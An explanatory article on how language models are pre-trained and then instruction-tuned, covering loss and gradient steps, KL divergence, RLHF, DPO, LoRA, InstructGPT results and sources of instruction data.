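# Instruction tuning and unlearning in large language models

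## What pre-training produces and what can be done to a model afterwards

A large language model is a statistical model of text that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a passage. It can write by adding one continuation after another. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict a very large body of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, developers train the network further to change how it behaves. Instruction tuning is a form of post-training that uses instructions paired with good responses so that the model learns to do what people ask. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen material, such as a private address or the text of a novel. Like pre-training, instruction tuning and many forms of unlearning use a loss to make many small corrections to the network's weights.

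### Tokens, loss and the gradient step

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Splitting words keeps the vocabulary small, which saves memory because the network's first and last layers grow with the vocabulary. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of four tokens, "quick", "fast", "er" and "est", which are enough to spell quick, quicker, quickest, fast, faster and fastest.

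One sentence supplies many training examples. In "My cat likes playing with the ball", the network has to predict "cat" given "My", "with" given "My cat likes playing", and so on to the end. The text contains the right answers, so nobody needs to label anything, which is why developers can train on billions or trillions of tokens.

At each position the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the network has read "My cat likes playing with the" and gives "ball" a probability of 0.5. The loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Had it given "ball" only 0.01, the loss would have been 4.61. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and each halving of the probability adds another 0.69, without limit. Over a whole text of tokens x₁ to xₘ, where x₀ is a fixed start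 symbol, the losses add up:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

θ stands for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) explains that multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole sequence. The sum above is therefore minus the log of the probability that the model assigns to the entire text. Lowering the loss makes the training text more probable, which is the only aim of pre-training.

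The lowering happens in gradient steps. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a short distance against its slope:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The effect of a step is easiest to see at the last layer, which gives every token a raw score that the softmax formula then turns into a probability. The slope of the loss with respect to the true token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. For any other token, the slope is the token's own probability. In the example, the slope for "ball" is −0.5 when the model gave it 0.5, and −0.99 when the model gave it 0.01. The step raises the score of "ball" in both cases, but about twice as much in the second, and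 it lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. The same calculation runs backwards through the earlier layers. Developers average the slopes over a batch of texts, take the step, and go on to the next batch.

### The base model

Pre-training produces a base model. Current projects often do this in stages. The report on *Olmo 3* (2025), an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists a main pre-training stage, a "midtraining" stage and an extension to longer texts, all before post-training.

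To produce text, a program uses the base model's probabilities to pick the next token (the most probable one, or a random draw), appends it, and repeats. The resulting continuation may or may not resemble an answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows what Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, wrote after the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly began with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline in a gambling law, an international convention on plant varieties, and several facts about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same base model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, and stopped. The base model's output is not obviously a bad prediction of web text, since many pages consist of loosely related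 facts.

The pre-training loss has no term for truth, courtesy or privacy. It scores a recipe, an insult in a forum thread and a phone number on a personal page by the same rule. If the model gives a probability of 0.01 to the next word of the recipe, "flour", or to the next digit of the phone number, the loss is 4.61 in both cases, and the gradient step raises the score of the correct token by the same amount. Training favours one passage over another only when that passage, or something like it, occurs more often. A phone number that appears once in trillions of tokens gets very few updates that raise its score, and whether it stays recoverable depends on memorisation, the storage of specific training text in the weights.

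In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) note that a model trained with the standard pre-training objective learns to imitate falsehoods, offensive comments, personal information and bad code, along with everything else in its internet text. They pre-trained a small model of 124 million weights this way on about two million documents, generated 4,096 short texts from it without a prompt, and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. The average probability of toxicity was 0.014, or about one toxic text in seventy if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. The model was tiny by present standards, and the figure depends on the corpus and the classifier, so it should not be applied to current systems.

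Blanco-Justicia and colleagues describe how badly configured services expose personal or internal records, which search engines then index. These records can end up in training sets.

Leaving all such text out might not give developers what they want either. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, while its own code should follow the rarer good examples. Likewise, a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds without asserting it in half its answers. Next-token prediction does not separate knowing about a kind of text from producing it.

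### Training on examples of good output

Post-training has usually taken little compute compared with pre-training, though its share is growing. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, took 147,000 GPU hours, while pre-training its base model took 2.8 million.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect inputs paired with the outputs they want and continue training with the same loss and gradient step as in pre-training, except that usually only the output tokens count towards the loss. In an example from Xiao and Zhu, the input asks for the square of 2 and the output is "The result is 4". The model reads the whole sequence, but training corrects only its predictions of the output, so it isn't trained to write the request.

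The amount of data used at this stage varies widely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used about 13,000 training prompts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the open Olmo 3 procedure, used 2.1 million examples.

Ouyang and colleagues also found that the loss on held-out demonstrations began to get worse after one pass through the training demonstrations, yet continuing to sixteen passes produced responses that people liked better. Predicting the exact words of a good answer is evidently an imperfect proxy for giving one. Somebody also has to write every demonstration, and it is often easier to recognise a good response than to write one. Preference optimisation takes advantage of this by training on comparisons, making the preferred responses more likely than the rejected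 ones.

### How far a model has moved

Further training can damage abilities that the model already had, so developers need a measure of the change. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

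The divergence is the average, over texts y drawn from the new model π, of the log of π's probability for the text divided by the reference model's. For example, if only two next tokens are possible, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 while the new model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The divergence between identical models is zero. The measure is not symmetric, so drawing the samples from the reference model and inverting the ratio gives a different result, about 0.51 in this example.

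Nobody can list every possible text, so researchers estimate the average from samples. Korbak and colleagues, for instance, drew 4,096 texts from GPT-3 to estimate how far their own models' output was from GPT-3's. KL divergence compares outputs and does not directly measure differences in weights. An estimate also covers only the kind of text in the sample, so two models can look almost identical on everyday prompts and still differ sharply on a rare one.

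### Training on preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines human comparisons with a KL-divergence penalty. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learned to score responses so that the gap between two scores matched the odds that a labeller would prefer one response to the other. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then trained the language model to maximise the score minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. However, their preferences were noisy, and two labellers who had produced training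 data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without generating new text during training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best solution to the RLHF objective ties the reward to the model's own probabilities, which leads to a loss on each pair of responses, preferred (w) and rejected (l), to a prompt x:

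$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how closely the new model is kept to the reference model. Training normally starts with the two models identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ gives 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. A gradient step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, most strongly for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. Only the difference between the two terms enters the loss, so the loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, provided that the rejected one drops faster.

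Many recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and the order of the stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) traces several open models through their published intermediate versions. OLMo 2 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and one line of OLMo 3 skipped SFT.

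### Changing a model through a small add-on

All these methods can update every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources for a large network. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A layer's weights form a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces it with W₀ + BA, where B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. For a square matrix of GPT-3's width, 12,288, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 4 adjusts 98,304. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original.

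Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to adapt GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. On their benchmarks, the adapted models performed about as well as fully fine-tuned ones, or better. Anyone who has the add-on can also subtract BA to recover the original model and everything it contained.

### Two needs

Developers have two reasons to keep working on a base model. First, it does not reliably behave as they want. The Llama model, for example, named the right president but then went on to gambling law and plant varieties. Second, it has learned content they do not want, such as insults and phone numbers, because the pre-training loss applied to that text in the same way as it did to recipes.

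SFT and preference optimisation suit the problem of unreliable behaviour fairly well, since people can write or pick out good answers. They are less suited to the problem of unwanted content. The KL penalty in RLHF is meant to keep the new model close to the old one. When Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF had lowered scores on some standard language tasks, they recovered most of the loss by mixing pre-training text into the updates, which also pulls the model towards what it had learned earlier. Korbak and colleagues add that large models are resistant to forgetting their training data, and that this resistance increases with size.

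## Why a pre-trained model does not reliably do what it is asked

A base model continues documents, so it may continue a request instead of answering it. Fortune (2022) gave the example of the prompt "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old", to which GPT-3 might well respond with more phrases of the same kind. Ouyang and colleagues printed some real cases. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story requests, including one about a child with an imaginary friend. When given a short program and asked what one of its lists was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options without choosing one.

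The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, but they did not hand-pick the outputs. They also noted that GPT-3 answers the question about the program roughly half the time. The rest of the time it produces other text, presumably because the web contains writing exercises and exam papers as well as pages where someone answers.

Ouyang and colleagues call the pre-training objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They add that making a model bigger does not in itself fix this. A bigger model may just predict the same mixture of pages more accurately.

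### An answer as one continuation among several

A prompt is evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing. If t stands for a type of document, the probability of getting an answer is a sum over the types:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{t} P(t \mid \text{prompt}) \; P(\text{answer} \mid t, \text{prompt})$$

The prompt "What is the capital of France?" could come from a quiz list, a forum thread or a textbook. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

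| Document type | P(type given prompt) | P(answer given type) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz list | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Forum thread | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Textbook | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.29 |

The model answers 29% of the time. Most of the remaining 71% comes from the quiz list, where the usual continuation is another question. The low figure is not caused by ignorance of French geography.

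Now suppose the user first writes "My daughter has a geography test tomorrow and I'm stuck." Such a line is more common in forum threads than in quiz lists. If the probabilities move to 0.1 for the quiz list, 0.8 for the forum thread and 0.1 for the textbook, the total becomes 0.005 + 0.56 + 0.05, or about 0.62. The extra line has more than doubled the chance of an answer without changing the network's weights. However, moving probability between these types can never raise the total above 0.7, the chance of an answer in a forum thread, because some questions there get no answer. Going higher requires a prompt that points to a more helpful kind of document, or further training.

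The sum is ordinary probability theory and holds for any division of text into types that do not overlap. Whether a network does anything similar internally is a separate question. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that it does something close. Documents stay on one subject and in one style for a long stretch, so to predict the next token well, a network has to infer a hidden property of the whole document, which the researchers call a concept. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) gives the general formula, which replaces the sum over types with an integral over concepts. Xie and colleagues' experiments used a small synthetic dataset built for the purpose, so they show that the mechanism can arise but are weaker evidence that it explains the behaviour of a model trained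 on the web.

### What examples in the prompt repair

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the request. On the document-type account, it works because the examples are strong evidence about the document's type. The invented numbers from earlier can illustrate this, if we assume that each question in a document is answered independently with the probability for its type. One answered question at the start of the prompt multiplies each type's weight by that probability, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. The quiz list falls from 0.6 to 0.10, the forum thread rises from 0.3 to 0.72, and the textbook rises from 0.1 to 0.17. The chance that the next question gets an answer rises from 0.29 to 0.60. A second example raises it to 0.67 and a third to 0.68, so most of the benefit comes from the first example.

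With enough examples, a base model can do very well on a task with a fixed format. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) gave models eight worked solutions before each problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of twenty attempts was correct. The base version of Llama 3 70B solved 95.4%, compared with 91.5% for the instruction-tuned version, and the base version of Kimi K2 solved 97.9%, compared with 95.8%. This scoring is generous, because a model that goes off task in half its attempts can still get full marks. Small base models did not always match their instruction-tuned versions. On Math-500, a harder set, a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights solved 29.0% before instruction tuning and 67.2% after.

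Someone has to find or write the examples, and the model has to process them again with every request. Finding good ones can take a lot of work. To improve GPT-3's performance, two members of Ouyang and colleagues' team held a competition in which each spent an hour looking for text to place before the user's instruction. The order of the examples can also affect the result, and sometimes a prompt with no examples works better than one with several. Xie and colleagues reproduced both effects in their synthetic data. Examples also don't suit the way most people use an assistant. Someone who wants help with a letter to a landlord is unlikely to have three finished letters to paste in first. Developers can instead put one fixed dialogue before every request, which saves the user the work but still takes up space in the input.

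### The comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT had become the default model in the company's paid service. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on human demonstrations and preferences would do better than careful prompting.

The researchers compared models of three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights. The test prompts came from customers whose data they had not used in training. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, judged which of two outputs was better and rated each one from 1 to 7. They also recorded specific faults, such as ignoring the instruction or making up facts. Customers had written many of these prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results hardly changed when the researchers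 repeated the test on prompts sent to GPT-3.

With both models at 175 billion weights, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points). When the winning few-shot text preceded GPT-3's request, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4 points). Prompting roughly doubled GPT-3's share of wins, from 15% to 29%, but most of the gap remained. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

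InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3, though the size of the improvement depends on the test. On tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. Both were also tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. The paper's introduction says InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, while its results section calls the improvement small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size. InstructGPT could still accept a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and attributed one to "some experts".

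The toxicity results are more mixed. The models continued openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments designed to test for toxic continuations, and an automatic classifier and human raters scored the output. When the prompt included an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic texts than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt included an instruction to produce toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The training had mainly made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3.

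The preference figures come from a company testing its own product, and most comparisons were each judged by only one contractor to save money. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they had to guess what the customer who wrote each prompt wanted. Still, the gap of 85 to 15 is so large that these weaknesses seem unlikely to explain all of it.

### Instruction data in late pre-training

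Some later base models behave differently from GPT-3. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 mathematics questions with no examples or surrounding text. They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each response attempted an answer or continued the question. The three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family attempted an answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often. Both it and the Llama model attempted answers more often when the researchers placed the question inside a template, a fixed text that introduced a conversation between a user and an assistant.

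That same conversation template lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 38.2% with the bare question to 0.0%. Using four solved examples instead lowered it to 23.8%. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that Alibaba pre-trained the model on questions joined directly to their answers, so a bare question most closely resembled its training data. This would explain why both of the usual remedies reduced its score.

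Developers' own reports confirm the general practice. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, say that they added instruction data covering many tasks to the pre-training of Qwen2, as Alibaba had done with earlier Qwen models, in order to improve instruction following. They do not say how much. The Allen Institute for AI is more specific. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), its report on the predecessor of Olmo 3, lists 17 billion tokens of instruction data in the pool for midtraining. These came from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. For Olmo 3, the developers drew up a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens:

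| Part of the Olmo 3 midtraining mix | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| FLAN | 5.0% |
| Examples written for the supervised fine-tuning of Tülu 3 | 1.1% |
| Worked reasoning, mostly in mathematics and code | about 8% |
| Synthetic question-and-answer text | about 14% |

Much of the rest is web pages, code and mathematics. An Olmo 3 "base" model has trained on more than a billion tokens of post-training data before post-training starts. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that a growing number of mainstream models are trained on some instruction data during mid-training.

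*Olmo 3* tested the effect by comparing midtraining with and without the instruction data and worked reasoning, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including them raised the average score on tests for base models from 48.8 to 50.7, with the largest gain in mathematics, from 43.1 to 48.7. The experiment removed both kinds of data together and measured general ability, so it cannot show how much the instruction data alone helped the model to follow requests. *OctoThinker* (2025) isolated instruction data more cleanly, adding it as 1% of a midtraining mix. Models trained on it did better in later reinforcement learning, but only after 150 to 200 steps.

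Chat models use special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. *Olmo 3* reports that when these tokens were left in the midtraining data, the base model wrote them into its output. This broke the automatic reading of its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0. With ordinary words in place of the special tokens, the score was 46.02. The final mix separated messages with blank lines, so that an instruction and its response look like any other text.

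Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions. For each model, Xu measured the average difference in internal activations between prompts that asked for an analogy and prompts that asked for a literal explanation. Adding this difference to the activations while the model handled a neutral request should push it towards analogies. Another model scored the output from 1 to 5 for analogy quality, fluency and whether it addressed the request. The table gives the best combined score for each model.

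| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.38 | 3.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.36 | 3.90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.88 | 3.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.35 | 3.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.57 | 3.23 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.05 | 3.14 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.67 | 3.20 |

According to Xu, Google kept instruction data out of Gemma 2's pre-training, while Alibaba mixed it into Qwen2.5's. The Gemma base models scored only about 1.2 out of 5 for addressing the request, whatever Xu did to them. The Qwen base models scored much closer to their tuned versions. Xu concludes that the total amount of instruction data in a model's training matters more than whether the model is labelled "base" or "instruct".

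The pattern is consistent with that conclusion but does not prove it. The study tests only one style of explanation, and the three families differ in many ways besides their instruction data. Llama 3.1 also fits the conclusion less well, because it scored well above Gemma 2 even though Xu lists both as pre-trained without instruction data.

The term "base model" is now used loosely. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) defines a base model as one that has had no post-training, and describes midtraining data as unlabelled text from a particular domain. Olmo 3 Base has had no post-training, but its midtraining data include instruction data, which do not fit that description. Comparing such a model with its tuned version will tend to understate what instruction data contribute, since both versions have trained on some. Researchers still do not rely on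 base models to follow a request without examples. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), for instance, gave the base model three solved examples before the main test question, but gave the tuned model only the question.

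## How instruction tuning is done

Instruction tuning uses the same next-token loss and gradient step as pre-training, but developers format the text differently and usually compute the loss on only some of the tokens. They put most of their effort into the training examples.

### From one example to a weight update

A chat template joins an instruction and its response into one text, with markers showing where each turn starts and ends. If the instruction is "Name the capital of France." and the response is "Paris.", the text contains, in order, a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that closes the turn, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and an end marker. Longer conversations repeat this pattern.

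Many templates start with a system message, which sets conditions for the whole conversation. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes the company's small open model, whose default system message gives the current date, the model's knowledge cutoff date, and whether the model should write out its reasoning. If reasoning is off, the template starts the response with an empty reasoning section, and the model goes straight to the answer.

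A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. Each marker usually has its own token. *Olmo 3* added more special tokens to the Instruct model for tool calls, in which the model writes a request for a program to run a search or some other function. Early tests suggested that this worked better than marking the calls with ordinary text.

A mask m restricts the loss to the response. It is 1 for every response token, including the end marker, and 0 for everything else:

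$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t} \sum_{t} m_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose that, partway through training, the model gives the three response tokens the probabilities below. The last column shows p − 1, which is the slope of each token's loss with respect to that token's score, as in pre-training.

| Response token | Probability | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
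| "." | 0.25 | 1.39 | −0.75 |
| End marker | 0.8 | 0.22 | −0.20 |

The losses add up to 2.30, and their mean is 0.77. The gradient step raises the scores of all three tokens and raises the full stop's score the most. It also changes how the network processes the instruction, because the prediction of "Paris" depends on what the network computed from the earlier tokens. The mask only excludes the predictions of the instruction's own tokens from the loss.

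When someone uses the finished model, a program puts the request into the same template, ending with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The program stops generation when the model produces the end marker. A model that had never trained on that token would be unlikely to produce it and might carry on into another question, as base models do.

Real training combines the losses from a batch of many examples, and there is more than one way to do this. If a program averages the loss within each small group of texts and then averages the groups, a token in a three-token response can weigh a hundred times as much as one in a 300-token response. Summing the losses gives every token the same weight. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) found that the Allen Institute for AI summed the loss for the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2, although the training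 software's default at the time was the mean.

### Which tokens count, and how hard to train

Developers can count the loss on the prompt as well. In a summarising task with a 300-token article and a 30-token summary, however, the article would supply about 91% of the tokens in the average, so most of the training would go into predicting articles. Still, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* that counting the prompt can help when the training set is small or its responses are short compared with its instructions. They attribute this to reduced overfitting, meaning that the model is less likely to fit the training examples too closely to do well on new ones. There is less reason to count the prompt when the training set is large and its responses are full-length. When training SmolLM3, Hugging Face masked the user's turns and the results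 of tool calls. Those results come from other programs, and the model should not learn to make them up.

The mask can also treat tokens within a response differently. In *Forgetting*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a reference model on part of the data and checked which response tokens had become easier to predict. They kept the 70% to 80% of tokens that had improved most and gave the rest a negative weight, so that training made those tokens less likely. With Llama 3.1 8B, this improved results by 8.25% over ordinary training on all response tokens, and by 4.21% over ignoring the rejected ones. Performance fell when the researchers used the obvious cut-off and rejected only the tokens that had become harder to predict, so the method does not cleanly separate good tokens from bad ones.

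The learning rate for instruction tuning is usually lower than in pre-training, since large steps could damage what the model has already learned. The Olmo 3 developers used 0.00008 for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, with batches of about a million tokens. They tried several rates and chose among the resulting models by comparing benchmark scores and reading their answers to a set of questions.

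Developers tend to make more passes over smaller datasets. InstructGPT's developers made sixteen passes over about 13,000 examples, Hugging Face made four over 1.8 billion tokens, and the Olmo 3 developers made two over more than two million examples. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can detect what a model trained on, repeated the Olmo 3 fine-tuning with the same learning rate and number of passes.

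The Olmo 3 developers used between 8 and 64 high-end GPUs for full training of the 7-billion-weight Instruct model, more than many groups have. Developers using LoRA's small add-on typically adjust less than 1% as many numbers (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*). Whether LoRA reduces quality depends on the data. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models on code and mathematics and found that LoRA with the usual small additions learned less than full training but preserved more of the model's other abilities. That trade-off is probably acceptable for teaching a response format but worse for teaching a lot of new mathematics.

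### Existing language tasks rewritten as instructions

Researchers already had hundreds of labelled datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment classification, and the easiest way to get instruction data was to rephrase them. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) did this for FLAN in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets. A template might turn a film review and its label into a question about whether the reviewer liked the film, followed by the answer. They fine-tuned a model with 137 billion weights and tested it on kinds of tasks left out of its training. Without any solved examples in the prompt, it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. But the training made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new kinds of tasks.

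That threshold does not seem to apply to all models. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained an 11-billion-weight model, T0, on a similar collection. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets it had not trained on. It had a different architecture and different pre-training, and either difference could explain why a smaller model benefited.

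*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to 1,616 tasks, each with a written definition and examples. Training on more tasks kept improving performance on unseen tasks, but adding more examples of each task stopped helping much after about 64.

Researchers had designed the tasks in all three collections to be easy to score, so the answers are mostly short. This is a weakness because people often ask chatbots for other things. Ouyang and colleagues estimated that classification and question answering made up about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, and open-ended writing and brainstorming about 57%. Their contractors preferred InstructGPT's output to that of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN or T0 data nearly four times out of five.

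### Human demonstrations

InstructGPT's training data was closer to real use. Contractors wrote responses to prompts from customers and to prompts they had made up themselves. Training on these responses, followed by preference training, produced a model that contractors preferred to GPT-3 by a wide margin.

Demonstrations take people time to write, and difficult subjects require an expert. The responses also reflect the habits of the few dozen people who write them. Human-written datasets have become a small part of open training mixtures. For example, OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, supplied 7,132 of the 2.15 million prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct, or about 0.3%.

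### Examples written by models

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) replaced most of the human writing with output from a language model. The researchers started with 175 human-written tasks. They showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, asked for new ones, and had it write inputs and outputs for them. They discarded any instruction too similar to one they already had and added the others to the pool for the next round. This produced about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on its own output raised its score on *Super-NaturalInstructions* by 33 points, nearly to the level of an early InstructGPT.

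The researchers checked 200 of the examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 54% of the examples were correct in every part. The data still helped surprisingly much, possibly because even a faulty answer shows that an instruction should be followed by an answer.

Stanford's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used a simplified version of the method with a stronger teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The developers generated 52,000 examples for less than $500 and fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them for less than $100. In a small blind comparison that the developers judged, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. They also reported that Alpaca made confident errors, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

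Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of imitation more thoroughly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the models' responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, imitation training closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT unless the training data covered the task. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the crowdworkers often missed the errors in their responses. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

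Imitation can transfer ability if the model trains on enough examples of the right tasks. Developers trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3 on 2.27 million examples, or 45.4 billion tokens, about 300 times the largest amount in the ChatGPT experiment. The mathematics examples contained complete worked reasoning from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. After this stage alone, the 7-billion-weight model solved 69.6% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition. Fine-tuning was not the only cause, because the base model had already trained on worked reasoning. But the score depends on correct answers, so the model could not have achieved it by imitating style alone.

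Developers also check model-written responses where they can. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) gave five models prompts with up to five explicit requirements, such as a length limit or a word to include. The best model, a 72-billion-weight Qwen, met every requirement 26% of the time, and the worst, an 8-billion-weight Llama, did so 6% of the time. Without filtering, most training examples written by any of these models would have missed at least one requirement. For data of this kind, the Olmo 3 developers ran a checking program on each response and kept only those that passed.

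### Small curated sets

While synthetic datasets were growing, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-weight LLaMA on only 1,000 examples, with no preference training. The researchers selected 750 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for creative writing, based on quality and variety. They wrote another 200 examples themselves in a consistent, helpful style and took the last 50 from *Super-NaturalInstructions*.

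Human judges rated LIMA's responses equal to or better than GPT-4's on 43% of 300 test prompts, and equal to or better than text-davinci-003's on 65%. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. In a separate test of a 7-billion-parameter model, increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples from 2,000 to 32,000 did not improve the responses, but filtering the examples for quality raised the average rating by about half a point on a six-point scale.

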